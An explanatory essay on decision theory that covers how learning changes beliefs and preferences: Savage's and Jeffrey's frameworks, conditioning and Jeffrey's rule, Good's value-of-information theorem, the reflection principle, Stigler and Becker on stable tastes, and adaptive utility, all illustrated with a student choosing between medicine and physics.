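# How learning changes beliefs and preferences, and what decision theory can treat as fixed

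## What a decision analysis takes as fixed

Decision theory is the study of how an agent's choices should fit with its beliefs and wants. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, most often a single person. In the standard version, expected utility theory, probabilities represent beliefs and numbers called utilities represent wants. The probabilities change as evidence comes in, but the utilities usually stay fixed as a starting point for the agent's reasoning.

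However, people do come to want different things, often as they learn something. A student drops a subject after studying it for a term, or a new parent loses interest in travel. Some of these changes seem to come from new information, with the person's underlying wants unchanged, while others seem to be changes in the person. The difference matters to anyone trying to explain or criticise a choice, and to anyone who has to plan for a change they expect in themselves.

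### A student's choice

Suppose a student has offers to study medicine and physics and can accept only one. She thinks there is a 50% chance that she is suited to clinical work. A medical career is worth 10 to her if she is suited to it and 0 if she is not. A career in physics is worth 6 either way.

| | Suited to clinical work (probability 0.5) | Not suited (probability 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Study medicine | 10 | 0 |
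| Study physics | 6 | 6 |

The rows are acts. The columns are states of the world, meaning features that affect the result and that she does not control. Each cell stands for an outcome and shows its utility, a numerical measure of how much she wants it. The expected utility of an act is the average of its possible utilities, each weighted by its probability:

- Medicine: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5
- Physics: 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 6 = 6

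If she maximises expected utility she picks physics, even though the outcome she wants most is a medical career that suits her.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes a way of measuring these utilities that goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1926 and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. The student is offered a choice between physics and a lottery over her best and worst outcomes, and the chances are adjusted until she does not mind which she gets. If that happens at a 0.6 chance of the suitable medical career and a 0.4 chance of the unsuitable one, physics lies six tenths of the way up her scale. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, so doubling every utility and adding one leaves her preferences unchanged. The table would then read 21, 1 and 13, with medicine scoring 11 and physics 13. A change in her utilities therefore has to be a change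 in the relative spacing of the outcomes.

She would switch from physics to medicine if the probability that she is suited to medicine rose above 0.6. With the odds still even, she would also switch if the value of a suitable medical career rose above 12 or the value of physics fell below 5. Someone who saw only her choice of course could not tell which of these had changed.

### Three senses of "fixed"

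When decision theorists hold the utility function fixed, they may mean only that the utilities do not change during one calculation. The student has to use the same 10, 0 and 6 throughout. If the 6 changed to 4 while she was working out the figure for medicine, she would be comparing what she wanted at one moment with what she wanted at another. Her utilities could still be different next year.

A stronger assumption is that utilities stay the same across a sequence of choices, for instance when the student enrols now and decides in two years whether to transfer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the best-known versions of expected utility theory concern a single choice at a single time, and uses the story of Ulysses to show what a sequence adds. Before sailing, Ulysses would most like to hear the sirens without being tied up and then go home. He would rather suffer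 the humiliation of being tied to the mast than stay on the sirens' island for ever. But he predicts that once he hears the song he will want to stay.

In port, Ulysses might assign a utility of 10 to sailing home untied, 7 to sailing home tied, and 0 to going to the island. Within earshot of the sirens, he might assign 10 to the island and 2 to sailing home. His utilities are fixed within each calculation, and he makes no mistake in either, but they differ between the two. So utilities that are fixed within each calculation can still change over a sequence of them.

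Utilities can also stay constant across a sequence of decisions and still change over a lifetime. The student may keep one set of utilities from her application to her first-year exams and have a quite different set at forty. Whether anyone's utilities last a lifetime is a factual question about people, and some economists hold that tastes never change. The fixed column of utilities in a decision table doesn't establish that a rational person's wants stay the same.

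### Basic and derived preferences

Suppose a woman is offered a choice between two lottery tickets and has no preference between them. Then she learns that the left one has the winning number, and she now prefers it. Her new preference is derived, meaning that it follows from other preferences together with beliefs. She already wanted to win, and she now believes that the left ticket wins. A basic preference, which some authors call "fundamental" or "intrinsic", rests on no further preference of the agent. Wanting to win may not be basic, since it may itself be derived from wanting what money buys.

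The student's preference for physics over medicine is likewise derived. It follows from how she ranks the outcomes and from the even odds.

The same preference can be basic for one person and derived for another. Suppose two believers both want to do good and to obey God. The first has a basic preference for doing good and wants to obey God because she thinks that God commands the good, while the second has a basic preference for obeying God and wants to do good because God commands it. A preference can also be both basic and derived, as when a citizen wants democracy for its own sake and also because she thinks it reduces corruption.

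The economist Ken Binmore calls a preference "intrinsic" if nothing a person could learn would change it. The philosopher Richard Bradley doubts that any preferences are basic in this sense. He observes that people usually want wealth and good health, but not where these would make others envious enough to kill them. Even a taste for chocolate ice cream over strawberry depends on beliefs. Bradley adds that expected utility theory doesn't need such basic preferences, because an agent's preferences between acts can be consistent with the values she puts on the consequences even if those values could change.

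The philosophers Strohmaier and Messerli reply that a preference may be basic and still change in response to information. They describe an outgoing person who receives a letter about the death of someone she loved and afterwards no longer cares for company. The news caused this change much as an illness might have, without her inferring that parties are less fun than she had supposed, and the preference it changed was not based on any other. So a change brought about by learning is not necessarily derived from other preferences. That depends on whether the new belief gave the person a reason to change, in light of something else she already wanted.

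On a more radical reading of Bradley's doubt, every preference depends on other preferences and beliefs, so none is basic. Strohmaier and Messerli reply that the chain of support would then be either infinite, which no finite mind could store, or circular. A person who prefers philosophy to finance because she prefers thought to money, and thought to money because she prefers philosophy to finance, gives little justification for either preference. In ordinary life, people also reach a point where they just like one thing more than another, such as the smell of old books more than that of perfume.

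The argument against an endless chain is strong. The argument against circles is weaker, since preferences might support each other in a web, as beliefs perhaps do. This weakness matters less than it may seem, because even in a web with no bottom layer, a change can start from a desire and spread. An analysis with a fixed utility function leaves out that change, just as it leaves out a change in a basic preference.

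### States of mind or summaries of choice

To say that one preference rests on another is to treat preferences as states of mind. On a rival view, a preference is a summary of what a person chooses or would choose. In 1938, Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference through choice and dropping mental states from economics altogether. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), economists have largely not gone that far, and Samuelson himself may have changed his mind. The encyclopedia's entry on decision theory, however, describes the choice-based view, which it calls "revealed preference theory", as popular among economists. It adds that most philosophers and decision theorists take a preference to be a kind of judgement that explains choice, though the choice-based view has recent defenders, at least for empirical economics.

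The two views treat change differently. Suppose the student spends a summer on a hospital ward and then picks medicine. She still thinks there is a 50% chance that she is suited to the work, and none of her other beliefs explains the switch. On the choice-based view, her utility function has changed, and nothing more needs explaining. The function summarized her dispositions to choose. Because those dispositions have changed and her beliefs do not explain the change, a different function now describes her.

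She may say that she *discovered* what she had wanted all along. But if her utilities only summarised her dispositions, and those favoured physics, it is unclear what there was to discover. She can defend the claim in two ways. She can redraw the table so that what she found out is a state of the world, as being suited to clinical work already is. The summer then raised the probability of that state and left her utilities unchanged. Or she can argue that even before the summer she was disposed to choose medicine once she had seen a ward, but had never had occasion to show it. Either way she needs evidence besides the switch itself, because otherwise any change could count as a discovery.

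Discovering a preference is easier to make sense of if preferences are states of mind, but even then a new preference may not have been there to discover. A person's ranking can have gaps, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes gaps that can close in only one way from gaps that can close in several. If the gaps can close in only one way, a complete ranking may already underlie the incomplete one, and introspection, observation or inference can reveal it. If they can close in several ways, nothing yet determines how they will close. If the student had no settled ranking of ward work against research, the summer may have revealed a preference she already had or given her a new one. This distinction is harder to express on the choice-based view, because if preferences merely represent choices and the person must choose something, her ranking has no gaps.

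### Where Savage and Jeffrey locate a change

Expected utility theory has two leading formulations, and they place a change of preference differently. In the one that Leonard Savage published in 1954, an act is a function that assigns an outcome to every state. With *P* for the probability of a state and *u* for the utility of an outcome, the expected utility of an act *f* is

U(f) = Σ u(f(sᵢ)) · P(sᵢ)

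where the sum runs over the states sᵢ. Only outcomes have basic utilities and only states have probabilities; preferences between acts follow from the two. If the student's ranking of medicine and physics reverses, then *P* has changed, or *u* has changed, or she has redrawn the table with different acts, states or outcomes.

Savage also proved that if an agent's preferences obey his axioms (the general rules his theory sets for rational preferences), exactly one probability function fits them, together with a utility function that is unique apart from its zero and unit. In principle, then, we can tell a change of belief from a change of utility by observing enough choices. Medicine would score 7 if the probability of being suited rose to 0.7, or if the odds stayed even and a suitable medical career became worth 14. We can separate these cases by offering the student a choice between two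 bets with the same prize, one that pays if she turns out to be suited and one that pays if a fair coin lands heads. If she used to be indifferent between the bets and now prefers the one on herself, her belief has changed. If she is still indifferent, her utilities have changed instead.

The test assumes that the prize is worth as much to her whether or not she is suited. Savage built that assumption into his axioms, so outcomes must be described specifically enough that their value does not depend on the state. The table must therefore count a medical career that suits her and one that does not as separate outcomes. The states must also be independent of the acts. If medical training tends to make people suited to clinical work, the student cannot use "suited" as a state and needs something like "would become suited if trained".

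Richard Jeffrey, in 1965, did away with these divisions. In his theory acts, states and outcomes are all propositions, and a single measure of desirability covers every proposition that the agent considers possible. The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways in which it could be true, weighted by how probable each is given that it is true:

Des(p) = Σ Des(pᵢ) · P(pᵢ | p)

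With the student's numbers, the formula again gives 5 for "I study medicine". Suppose instead that training makes people suited to medicine, so that the probability of her being suited given that she studies it is 0.7. The formula then gives 7, and she doesn't need to redescribe anything.

The pᵢ do not have to be ultimate outcomes. "I study medicine and am suited to it" may have a desirability of 10 because it is worth 12 if she finds a post near her family and 8 if she does not, at even odds. When she learns that there are no such posts, its desirability falls to 8. An analyst who follows Savage would say that the outcomes were too coarse and that her utilities had not changed. In Jeffrey's framework the desirability of the proposition has changed, and his formula does not distinguish this from a change in her basic values. The formal models of changed desirabilities use this flexibility.

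An analyst can restore the distinction between learning and a change in what the agent wants by stipulating which utilities are basic. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* starts with the utilities of "concerns", propositions that settle everything the agent cares about, and extends these to all other propositions. A change in the utility of a concern then counts as a change in what she wants, while a change in only the other utilities counts as learning.

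We may not be able to tell from preferences alone which of these has happened. Ethan Bolker proved the theorem behind Jeffrey's theory, and it lacks the uniqueness of Savage's result. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the same preferences can fit two probability functions that disagree even about which of two propositions is more likely. An economist who accepts only choices as evidence will find that unwelcome. The philosopher James Joyce thinks this is how it should be, because reasonable conditions on preference should not be enough to fix a person's beliefs. He would add separate conditions on belief to fix them.

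## How learning facts changes preferences while utilities stay the same

Sometimes a person's preference changes only because she has found out a fact. Take the student who is choosing between medicine and physics. Suppose that before she answers her offers, her old biology teacher agrees to write a report on whether she would make a good doctor. If she is suited to clinical work, the report will be favourable with probability 0.8. If she is not, it will still be favourable with probability 0.4. Starting from even odds that she is suited, she gives the four combinations these probabilities:

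| | Favourable report | Unfavourable report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suited | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Not suited | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |

### Conditioning and Jeffrey's rule

If the report is favourable, the student can strike out the second column. The two cases that remain had probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2, and nothing she has learned changes their ratio. The probability that she is suited therefore becomes 0.4 / 0.6, or two thirds. This is conditioning: replacing one's probabilities by the old probabilities conditional on what one has learned. For any proposition *A*, and evidence *E* that had some chance of being true,

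P_new(A) = P(A | E) = P(A & E) / P(E)

Medicine now has an expected utility of 10 × 2/3, or about 6.67, so she prefers it to physics, which has a utility of 6. An unfavourable report would lower the probability that she is suited to medicine to 0.1 / 0.4, or 0.25. Medicine would then have an expected utility of 2.5, and she would still prefer physics. The utilities are 10, 0 and 6 throughout, so a fixed utility function can account for the whole change in this derived preference.

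The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* divides conditioning into two stages. An experience first raises the probability of the evidence to 1, without any inference, and the person then infers new probabilities for everything else. But experience often leaves people less than certain. If the teacher reads the report to the student over a bad telephone line and the student ends up 90% sure that it was favourable, she can't strike out either column.

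Jeffrey proposed a more general rule for such cases. It applies to a partition, a set of possibilities E₁, E₂ and so on of which exactly one is true. Given the new probabilities of these possibilities, the new probability of any other proposition is

P_new(A) = Σ P(A | Eᵢ) · P_new(Eᵢ)

For the student this gives 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.625. Medicine is worth 6.25, so she still switches, though medicine now leads by a smaller margin. If she were less than 84% sure that the report was favourable, she would stay with physics. Conditioning is the special case in which one possibility gets a probability of 1.

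Jeffrey's rule is correct only if the experience affects her other beliefs entirely by changing the probabilities in the partition. If the warmth in the teacher's voice also suggested how strongly he favoured her, the probability that she is suited *given* a favourable report would no longer be two thirds, and she would need a finer partition. The rule also doesn't determine how sure the telephone call should have made her that the report was favourable.

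### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a short proof that free information never lowers expected utility. Under the proof's assumptions, waiting for the report won't lower the student's expected utility if the delay itself does her no harm. Brian Skyrms sets out the proof and its assumptions in *The Value of Knowledge*.

Let A₁, A₂ and so on be the available acts, and e₁, e₂ and so on the possible results of an observation. EU(Aⱼ | eₖ) is the expected utility of an act according to the probabilities that the agent would have after a given result. If she chooses now, she has to pick one act to cover every result, so the best she can do is

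max_j Σ_k P(eₖ) · EU(Aⱼ | eₖ)

If she waits, she can pick the best act for each result separately. The value of waiting is

Σ_k P(eₖ) · max_j EU(Aⱼ | eₖ)

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes the expected utility of choosing now as the maximum of a weighted average, and that of learning the result before choosing as the average of the maxima. The second is never smaller. The act that is best now is still available after each result, so the best act at that point is at least as good. This holds for every result, so it also holds for the average over results. The two quantities are equal only if the act that is best now would still be among the best after every result that might occur.

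Suppose the student could take a free test that showed for certain whether she is suited. She would have a 0.5 probability of learning that she is and choosing medicine, for a utility of 10, and a 0.5 probability of learning that she is not and choosing physics, for a utility of 6. Her expected utility with the test is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8, compared with 6 if she chooses now. She should therefore be willing to give up as much as 2 units of utility for the test.

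The teacher's report is worth less, because it can mislead her. With it, her expected utility is 0.6 × 6.67 + 0.4 × 6 = 6.4. The theorem concerns expected utility and does not guarantee that she will end up better off. With probability 0.4 the report will be favourable and right, and she will get 10 instead of 6. But with probability 0.2 it will be favourable although she is unsuited, and she will get 0 instead of 6. A report that could never raise the probability that she is suited above 0.6 would be worth nothing to her, because she would study physics whatever it contained.

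Frank Ramsey had the idea in the 1920s, in a manuscript printed in 1990 as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points to another early version in a paper that Hosiasson published in 1931. Ramsey drew a graph of the value of the agent's best choice against the probability of the proposition. In the student's case, the line is flat at 6 until the probability that she is suited reaches 0.6, and then rises to 10. Evidence will move her to one of several points on the line, some to the left of where she is now and some to the right. Because the line never bends downwards, the average height of these points cannot be less than the height of the line at their average position.

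That average position is her present probability, so the argument does not require her to become certain of anything. Graves (1989) proved the result in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* for an agent who follows Jeffrey's rule. The student therefore has no reason to refuse the telephone call just because the line is bad.

### What the proof assumes

The proof's most important assumption is that the utility function stays the same after learning. The student uses her present utilities to evaluate waiting, but she will use her later utilities to choose an act. If they are the same, the act she chooses after each result will also be the best one by her present utilities, given that result. If the information also changed her tastes, she might later choose something she now ranks low, and waiting could lower her expected utility.

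A related assumption is that the result itself doesn't change the value of what follows. This assumption fails if an unfavourable report would hurt the student's pride so much that she could no longer enjoy physics. Wheeler describes it as Bayesian lore that every supposed exception to Good's theorem involves a hidden harm of this kind. That defence works for hurt pride, but if every refusal of information counted as proof of a hidden harm, nothing people do could ever conflict with the theorem.

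The observation must also leave the states and the acts as they were. Skyrms illustrates this with a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until it is needed. He is then sure that the match is dry, because he lit it earlier to check. The test gave him accurate information but used up the match. The proof also assumes that the agent faces the same decision table before and after the observation, so it does not cover information that adds new possibilities.

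The agent has to be certain that she will respond well to what she learns. Skyrms imagines a prisoner whose captor is about to put a worm in his brain that will make him condition on the opposite of whatever a free experiment shows. He also imagines a compulsive loser, who conditions correctly and then picks the worst act available. Neither has reason to welcome the experiment. Someone who would go on collecting free information forever has no reason to welcome it either, since she would never act on what she learned.

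Finally, Good's proof uses Savage's version of expected utility theory, and the result fails in Jeffrey's version. Skyrms shows this with a variation on Newcomb's problem. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if she predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that you would also take a second box, which holds $1,000. Suppose she is right 90% of the time, and treat dollars as utilities. Jeffrey's formula weights outcomes by their probability given the act, so taking only the closed box is worth $900,000 and taking both is worth $101,000.

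Suppose you may look inside the closed box before choosing, and the predictor is just as accurate about people who look. Whatever you see, you will take both boxes, because doing so adds $1,000 to an amount you already know. You currently expect only $101,000 from looking and then taking both, so under Jeffrey's theory you should refuse to look. Good's theorem still holds in causal decision theory, which judges an act by what it would cause, not by what it is evidence for. Jeffrey's theory does not have this problem in the student's case as long as her choosing medicine is no evidence that she is suited to it.

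### Expected beliefs and the reflection principle

Before the report arrives, the student knows that she will end up with a probability of either two thirds or one quarter. The average of these, weighted by how likely each result is, is 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/4 = 0.5, which is what she believes now. This is no accident. For any agent who expects to condition on one of the results eₖ,

Σ P(eₖ) · P(A | eₖ) = Σ P(A & eₖ) = P(A)

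So a person who expects only to learn cannot expect to become more confident on average. If she were sure that tomorrow's evidence would raise her probability, she should have raised it already. The same holds for the value of an act when utilities are fixed. Medicine is worth 5 to her now, which is the average of 6.67 and 2.5 with the same weights. We can also apply the averaging test to changes of taste, but the result is harder to interpret.

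In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a stronger requirement, the reflection principle. Where P₀ stands for an agent's present probabilities and P₁ for those she will have at some later time,

P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r

Under the reflection principle, if the student supposes that she will later give *A* a probability of *r*, her present probability for *A* on that supposition should also be *r*. The averaging property follows from this principle but does not imply it. Suppose a hypnotist will make her certain that a coin landed heads or certain that it landed tails, choosing between the two at random. Her expected later probability for heads is 0.5, the same as her present one, so the averaging property holds. But supposing that she will be certain of heads gives her no reason to believe the coin landed heads, so she violates the reflection principle.

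Van Fraassen defended the Reflection principle with a Dutch book argument. A Dutch book is a set of bets that together guarantee the agent a loss, even though the agent considers each one fair when it is offered. Briggs's *Distorted Reflection* (2009) gives a general recipe for the bets.

For example, suppose the student thinks there is a 50% chance that someone will slip her a drug tonight. The drug would make her 90% confident that she is suited to clinical work, whether or not she is, and without it her confidence would not change. On the supposition that she gets it, she now puts the probability that she is suited at 0.5. Reflection requires 0.9. A bookmaker who knows all this proceeds as follows:

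- Today he buys from her, for $50, a ticket that pays $100 if she is suited. The sale is off unless she gets the drug.
- Today he also makes an even bet with her. She wins $20 if she gets the drug and loses $20 if she does not.
- If she gets the drug, he sells the ticket back to her tomorrow for $90, which she will then think is a fair price.

She ends up $20 poorer whether or not she gets the drug. If she gets it, she loses $40 on the ticket and wins $20 on the side bet. If she doesn't, the sale is cancelled and she loses $20 on the side bet.

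A similar set of bets supports conditioning. If the student planned to move to 0.9 after a favourable report, when her present probabilities imply two thirds, a bookmaker could exploit the gap in the same way. According to *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (Rescorla, 2016), van Fraassen concluded that people should both condition and obey the reflection principle. Some of his critics instead thought the reflection principle so implausible that something had to be wrong with betting arguments that run over time. If they were right, conditioning would lose one of its main defences.

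### When to defer to a later belief

The drug example suggests what is wrong with the reflection principle, since the student would be foolish to raise her confidence today merely because a drug might raise it tonight. Briggs collects several similar cases. In one, from David Christensen, a drug makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who is sure she is about to take it should not become 99% confident now.

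In William Talbott's example, you are eating spaghetti for dinner and know that you will later forget this meal. You will remember only that you eat spaghetti about one night in ten, so you will assign a probability of 0.1 to having had it tonight. Reflection requires you to adopt that probability now, while you are eating. Your later judgement will be sound, but you will have less evidence than you do now.

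Van Fraassen's defenders need to explain why these people are wrong to ignore their later beliefs, and the betting argument does not help much. Patrick Maher calls it fallacious in *Diachronic Rationality* (1992). One of his objections, as Briggs reports it, is that an agent can see the whole series of bets coming and decline the first ones. Christensen argued that beliefs held at different times need not be consistent, any more than the beliefs of two different people. But this argument would also remove the case against someone who plans to respond to evidence in ways her present beliefs do not support.

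Briggs tries to keep the argument for conditioning and give up the one for reflection. Someone who believes both that it is raining and that it is not is incoherent, because the two beliefs cannot both be true. But a person can coherently suspect that she has two contradictory beliefs, since the suspicion might well be correct. Briggs calls this suspicion self-doubt. Similarly, a person who violates conditioning is incoherent over time, while one who violates the reflection principle only suspects that she will be. The student loses money to the bookmaker because she reasonably expects that a drug may distort her judgement.

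Van Fraassen (1995) returned to the principle and tried to derive it from conditioning, without relying on bets. According to Briggs, Jonathan Weisberg found that this derivation fails because it confuses the opinions a person might really come to hold with the opinions she thinks she might come to hold. Someone who will in fact always condition may still suspect that she won't.

Briggs therefore restricts the principle to an agent who is certain that she will condition and that the evidence she conditions on will be true. If her later probability for *A* will be *r*, then she will have learned some true piece of evidence, and her present probability for *A* given that evidence is *r*. Since *A* has probability *r* given each such piece of evidence, it also has probability *r* given that one or another of them is true. In the student's case, being told that her later probability will be two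 thirds amounts to being told that the report will be favourable.

Few people can be certain that they will always respond correctly to evidence, so Briggs also gives a rule for the rest. They should take the later probability and subtract the amount by which they expect it to overshoot what the evidence supports. In Maher's example, you are 90% sure that a magician knows how a fair coin landed; otherwise he is guessing. He is so persuasive that you will be certain of whatever he tells you. If he reports heads, the probability of heads is 0.9 plus half of the remaining 0.1, or 0.95. So on the supposition that you will be certain of heads, you should be 95% confident now.

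Even the restricted principle can require someone to lower her confidence before contrary evidence arrives, which some people will dislike. Luc Bovens describes a scientist at a small-town university who believes she has strong evidence for a groundbreaking hypothesis. She also knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and with good reason. Briggs holds that she should lower her confidence now, provided that she expects the contrary evidence to be true and not misleading. I think Briggs is right, because the averaging property rules out keeping her confidence high while expecting such evidence to lower it, and the record of other scientists' failed discoveries is evidence she already has.

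What a person should do often depends on how she views the coming change in her beliefs. Briggs gives the example of an agnostic who is thinking of joining a university where all the professors hold that people may choose what to believe. She expects that after some years there she would be 90% confident that God exists. If she thinks the university would corrupt her judgement, she should give that later confidence no weight. If she thinks it would teach her to notice true evidence she now overlooks and respond to it correctly, she should defer to her later confidence. If she suspects a mixture, she should defer in part.

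The same distinction determines when Good's theorem applies. Skyrms shows that the theorem holds whatever rule the agent uses to change her beliefs, as long as her present probabilities satisfy a version of the reflection principle for that change, meaning that she regards it as learning. His example of a change that fails this condition comes from a version of the Ulysses story in which the sirens' song changes beliefs but not desires. Ulysses expects the song to convince him that the rocks are harmless. He does not take this as evidence about the rocks, and he has good reason to stop himself from hearing the song or, failing that, from acting on the resulting belief.

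## Whether a change of taste can be explained as learning

When the student switched to medicine after her teacher's report, her utilities stayed at 10, 0 and 6. Other changes look less like a response to evidence. Someone who sits through a dozen operas may come to love them, and a heroin user may take more and more of the drug, though neither has learned any obvious fact. Most people would say their tastes have changed, but some economists would disagree. They might say that only the cost of satisfying an old want has changed, or that people need experience to find out what they want.

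### Old wants at new prices

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* ("there is no disputing about tastes"), Stigler and Becker (1977) argued that economists can treat tastes as stable and much the same from person to person. Economists usually take the Latin maxim as advice to stop arguing once they have traced a difference in behaviour to a difference in taste. Stigler and Becker instead compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which nobody argues about because they will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. An economist who agrees has to keep looking for a difference in prices or incomes that explains the behaviour.

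They proposed to judge the assumption by how much it explained, without claiming to have proved it. They chose cases that seemed to count against it, including addiction and fashion.

Their argument depends on what people have tastes *for*. In the usual theory of the consumer, people want the goods they buy. In Stigler and Becker's version, people want "commodities" such as music appreciation or social distinction, which they produce for themselves out of goods, time and skill:

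U = U(Z₁, …, Zₘ), with Zᵢ = fᵢ(goods, time, skills, other inputs)

No shop sells the Zs, but each has a "shadow price", the cost to the person of producing one more unit. The function U stays the same throughout a person's life, while the shadow prices change.

The economist Alfred Marshall remarked that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to be. Stigler and Becker reply that listening builds up a stock of skill, which they call consumption capital. Suppose an hour of a listener's time is worth £12, and an hour of opera gives a novice one unit of appreciation and a practised listener three. A unit then costs the novice £12 and the practised listener £4. The practised listener consumes more appreciation for the same reason that people buy more bread when it gets cheaper. Young listeners also have a reason to put in extra hours, because they will benefit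 from the skill for decades. Older listeners have less reason to build the skill, so their attachment to music may be weaker.

Heroin use runs the stock down. The commodity is euphoria, and the more of it a user has had, the less he gets from each dose. Suppose a dose gives him 10 units at first and only 5 later, so each unit now costs twice as much. If he responded by halving his consumption of euphoria, he would still take one dose. But if his demand is inelastic, meaning that it responds little to price, he might cut back only to 8 units, which takes 1.6 doses. He then takes more heroin and gets less euphoria, even though his tastes haven't changed.

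On this account, inelastic demand causes addiction, not the other way around as people commonly suppose. Economists could test what the account implies about taxes. A tax on a harmfully addictive good should mainly take money from addicts without reducing their use much, while a tax on a good the account treats as beneficially addictive, such as music, should mainly reduce consumption.

Stigler and Becker suggest that changes in fashion, which look like changes in taste, can be explained by a stable desire for social distinction. They write a person's distinction as R = D + h, where D is what her social surroundings give her and h is what she adds by her own efforts. Distinction is scarce, so when her neighbours take up a new style, D falls, and she buys the new style to make up the loss. This would explain why people follow fashions in clothes and books, which others see and which do not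 last long, but not in car pistons. It also implies that people in rich countries will pay more attention to fashion than people in poor ones, even if everyone has the same tastes.

Stigler and Becker treat advertising as a source of information, while John Kenneth Galbraith held that it creates wants. Someone who does not know that berries contain vitamin C, for example, will not eat them to prevent scurvy. In their account, an advertisement persuades the consumer, rightly or wrongly, that each unit of the product will give her more of what she already wants.

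Of these cases, only advertising has to involve a change of belief. The opera lover has acquired a skill, and she may have known from the start how much she would enjoy opera once she had it. The analyst can keep her utility function fixed by describing the outcomes as units of appreciation instead of evenings at the opera. So an economist can deny that a person's tastes have changed without claiming that the person learned any fact.

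### Uncertainty about one's own tastes

Herbert Simon observed that an organism does not know how much it likes cheese until it has eaten some. Cyert and DeGroot (1987) point out in *Adaptive Utility* that standard decision theory does not provide for revising utilities in response to new information. In their theory, the agent is unsure which utility function is hers, so she assigns a probability to each candidate. She then compares the satisfaction she gets from an outcome with the satisfaction she expected, and updates the probabilities by conditioning.

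For example, suppose the student is sure that she would make a competent doctor but does not know how much she would like the life. She considers two candidates for her own utility function, A and B, equally likely:

| | Candidate A (probability 0.5) | Candidate B (probability 0.5) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career on the wards | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Career in a laboratory | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If she has to choose today, she should choose the laboratory. If she could first find out which function is hers, she would choose the wards under A and the laboratory under B, for an expected utility of 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 6 = 7. Finding out is therefore worth up to 1 unit to her, by the same reasoning used to value her teacher's report.

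Suppose she does a week of work experience, which she has a 75% chance of enjoying if A is correct and a 25% chance if B is. An enjoyable week raises the probability of A to 0.75, and a career on the wards is then worth 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 2 = 6.5, so she now prefers medicine. After a second enjoyable week, the probability of A is 0.9 and the career is worth 7.4. If the first week goes badly, the career is worth only 3.5. On this analysis she is finding out what she wanted all along, though friends who see her grow keener every week may say that hospital work has changed her.

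Lévy-Garboua, Owen and colleagues (2026) fitted a model of this kind to data from people who repeatedly chose between musical styles and rated their satisfaction after each choice.

Houlding (2008) writes in *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility* that adaptive utility theory received little attention after Cyert and DeGroot introduced it, and that nobody had examined its foundations. He argues that an agent who accepts the traditional axioms of utility should maximise the expected value of her uncertain utility.

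To take this average, she has to put the candidates on a common scale. The unit of a single utility function is arbitrary, but if we triple the numbers for A, to 24 and 18, and leave B alone, the wards are worth 13 on average and the laboratory 12, so she should choose medicine immediately. We cannot tell from her present choices between careers which scale is right, because tripling A's numbers affects those choices exactly as raising A's probability to 0.75 would. She needs some way to compare how much is at stake for her if A is correct with how much is at stake if B is.

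### The averaging test

Suppose the student has a fixed utility function *v* but does not know what it is. The value she now gives an outcome *x* is her expectation of *v(x)*, and the value she will give it later is her expectation in light of what she has learned by then. If eₖ are the things she might learn, the average of the later values is

Σ P(eₖ) · E[v(x) | eₖ] = E[v(x)]

The right-hand side is the value she gives *x* now. So if she is only learning about a fixed taste, her present expected utility for an outcome must equal the average of the values she might give it later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Beliefs have the same averaging property, and here it applies to her beliefs about her own utilities.

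The work experience passes this test. A career on the wards is worth 5 to the student now, and after a week it will be worth 6.5 or 3.5 at even odds, which average 5. If a whole summer would settle the question, the value would become 8 or 2, which also average 5.

Suppose a student has watched older students go through the same training and is sure that a career on the wards, worth 5 to her today, will be worth either 7 or 9 to her when she finishes. Whatever odds she gives the two values, their average is at least 7. Learning alone cannot explain this change. If she regarded the later values as better estimates of a taste she already has, she would have raised her estimate to at least 7 as soon as she foresaw them.

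The test concerns what she expects, so a rise that surprises her is no evidence against learning. She might think 8 and 2 equally likely and end up at 8. An observer who sees only that rise cannot tell whether she discovered a taste or acquired one. But if many students started with the same well-founded expectations, the rises and falls should roughly cancel out, and a rise in the group's average would suggest that something besides learning was involved.

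A change can also pass the test without being learning. If a drug will set the value she places on ward work to 8 or 2 on the toss of a coin, the average is still 5, but any later enthusiasm won't be evidence of her present tastes. The drug is like the hypnotist who makes people certain of heads or tails at random.

Here too, the student needs a fixed scale. She could set it with two outcomes she expects to feel the same about later as she does now, say long unemployment at 0 and running her own hospital at 10. A ward career rises from 5 to 7 if she would now swap it for an even chance of the two but later insists on a 70% chance of the hospital and a 30% chance of unemployment. If she also expects her feelings about unemployment or the hospital to change, she has no fixed scale for measuring the change in her taste.

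The test also requires the outcome to stay the same. A novice who knows that practice will make opera more rewarding can foresee that an evening of it, worth 5 to her now, will be worth 7 or 9. She fails the test, but Stigler and Becker would say that her tastes are constant, because an evening of opera is a different outcome once she has a trained ear. A failed test therefore rules out learning alone as the explanation, but it doesn't show whether the person's tastes will change or the analyst has treated two different outcomes as one.

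### Telling the two apart from choices

So far the test relies on the student to report her expectations. Duraj (2018), in *Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility*, shows how an observer could apply it from her choices instead. In his model, an agent makes decisions over several periods. In each period she has beliefs about the world and a utility function, and the observer sees neither. The observer does see how often she chooses each option and what then happens in the world.

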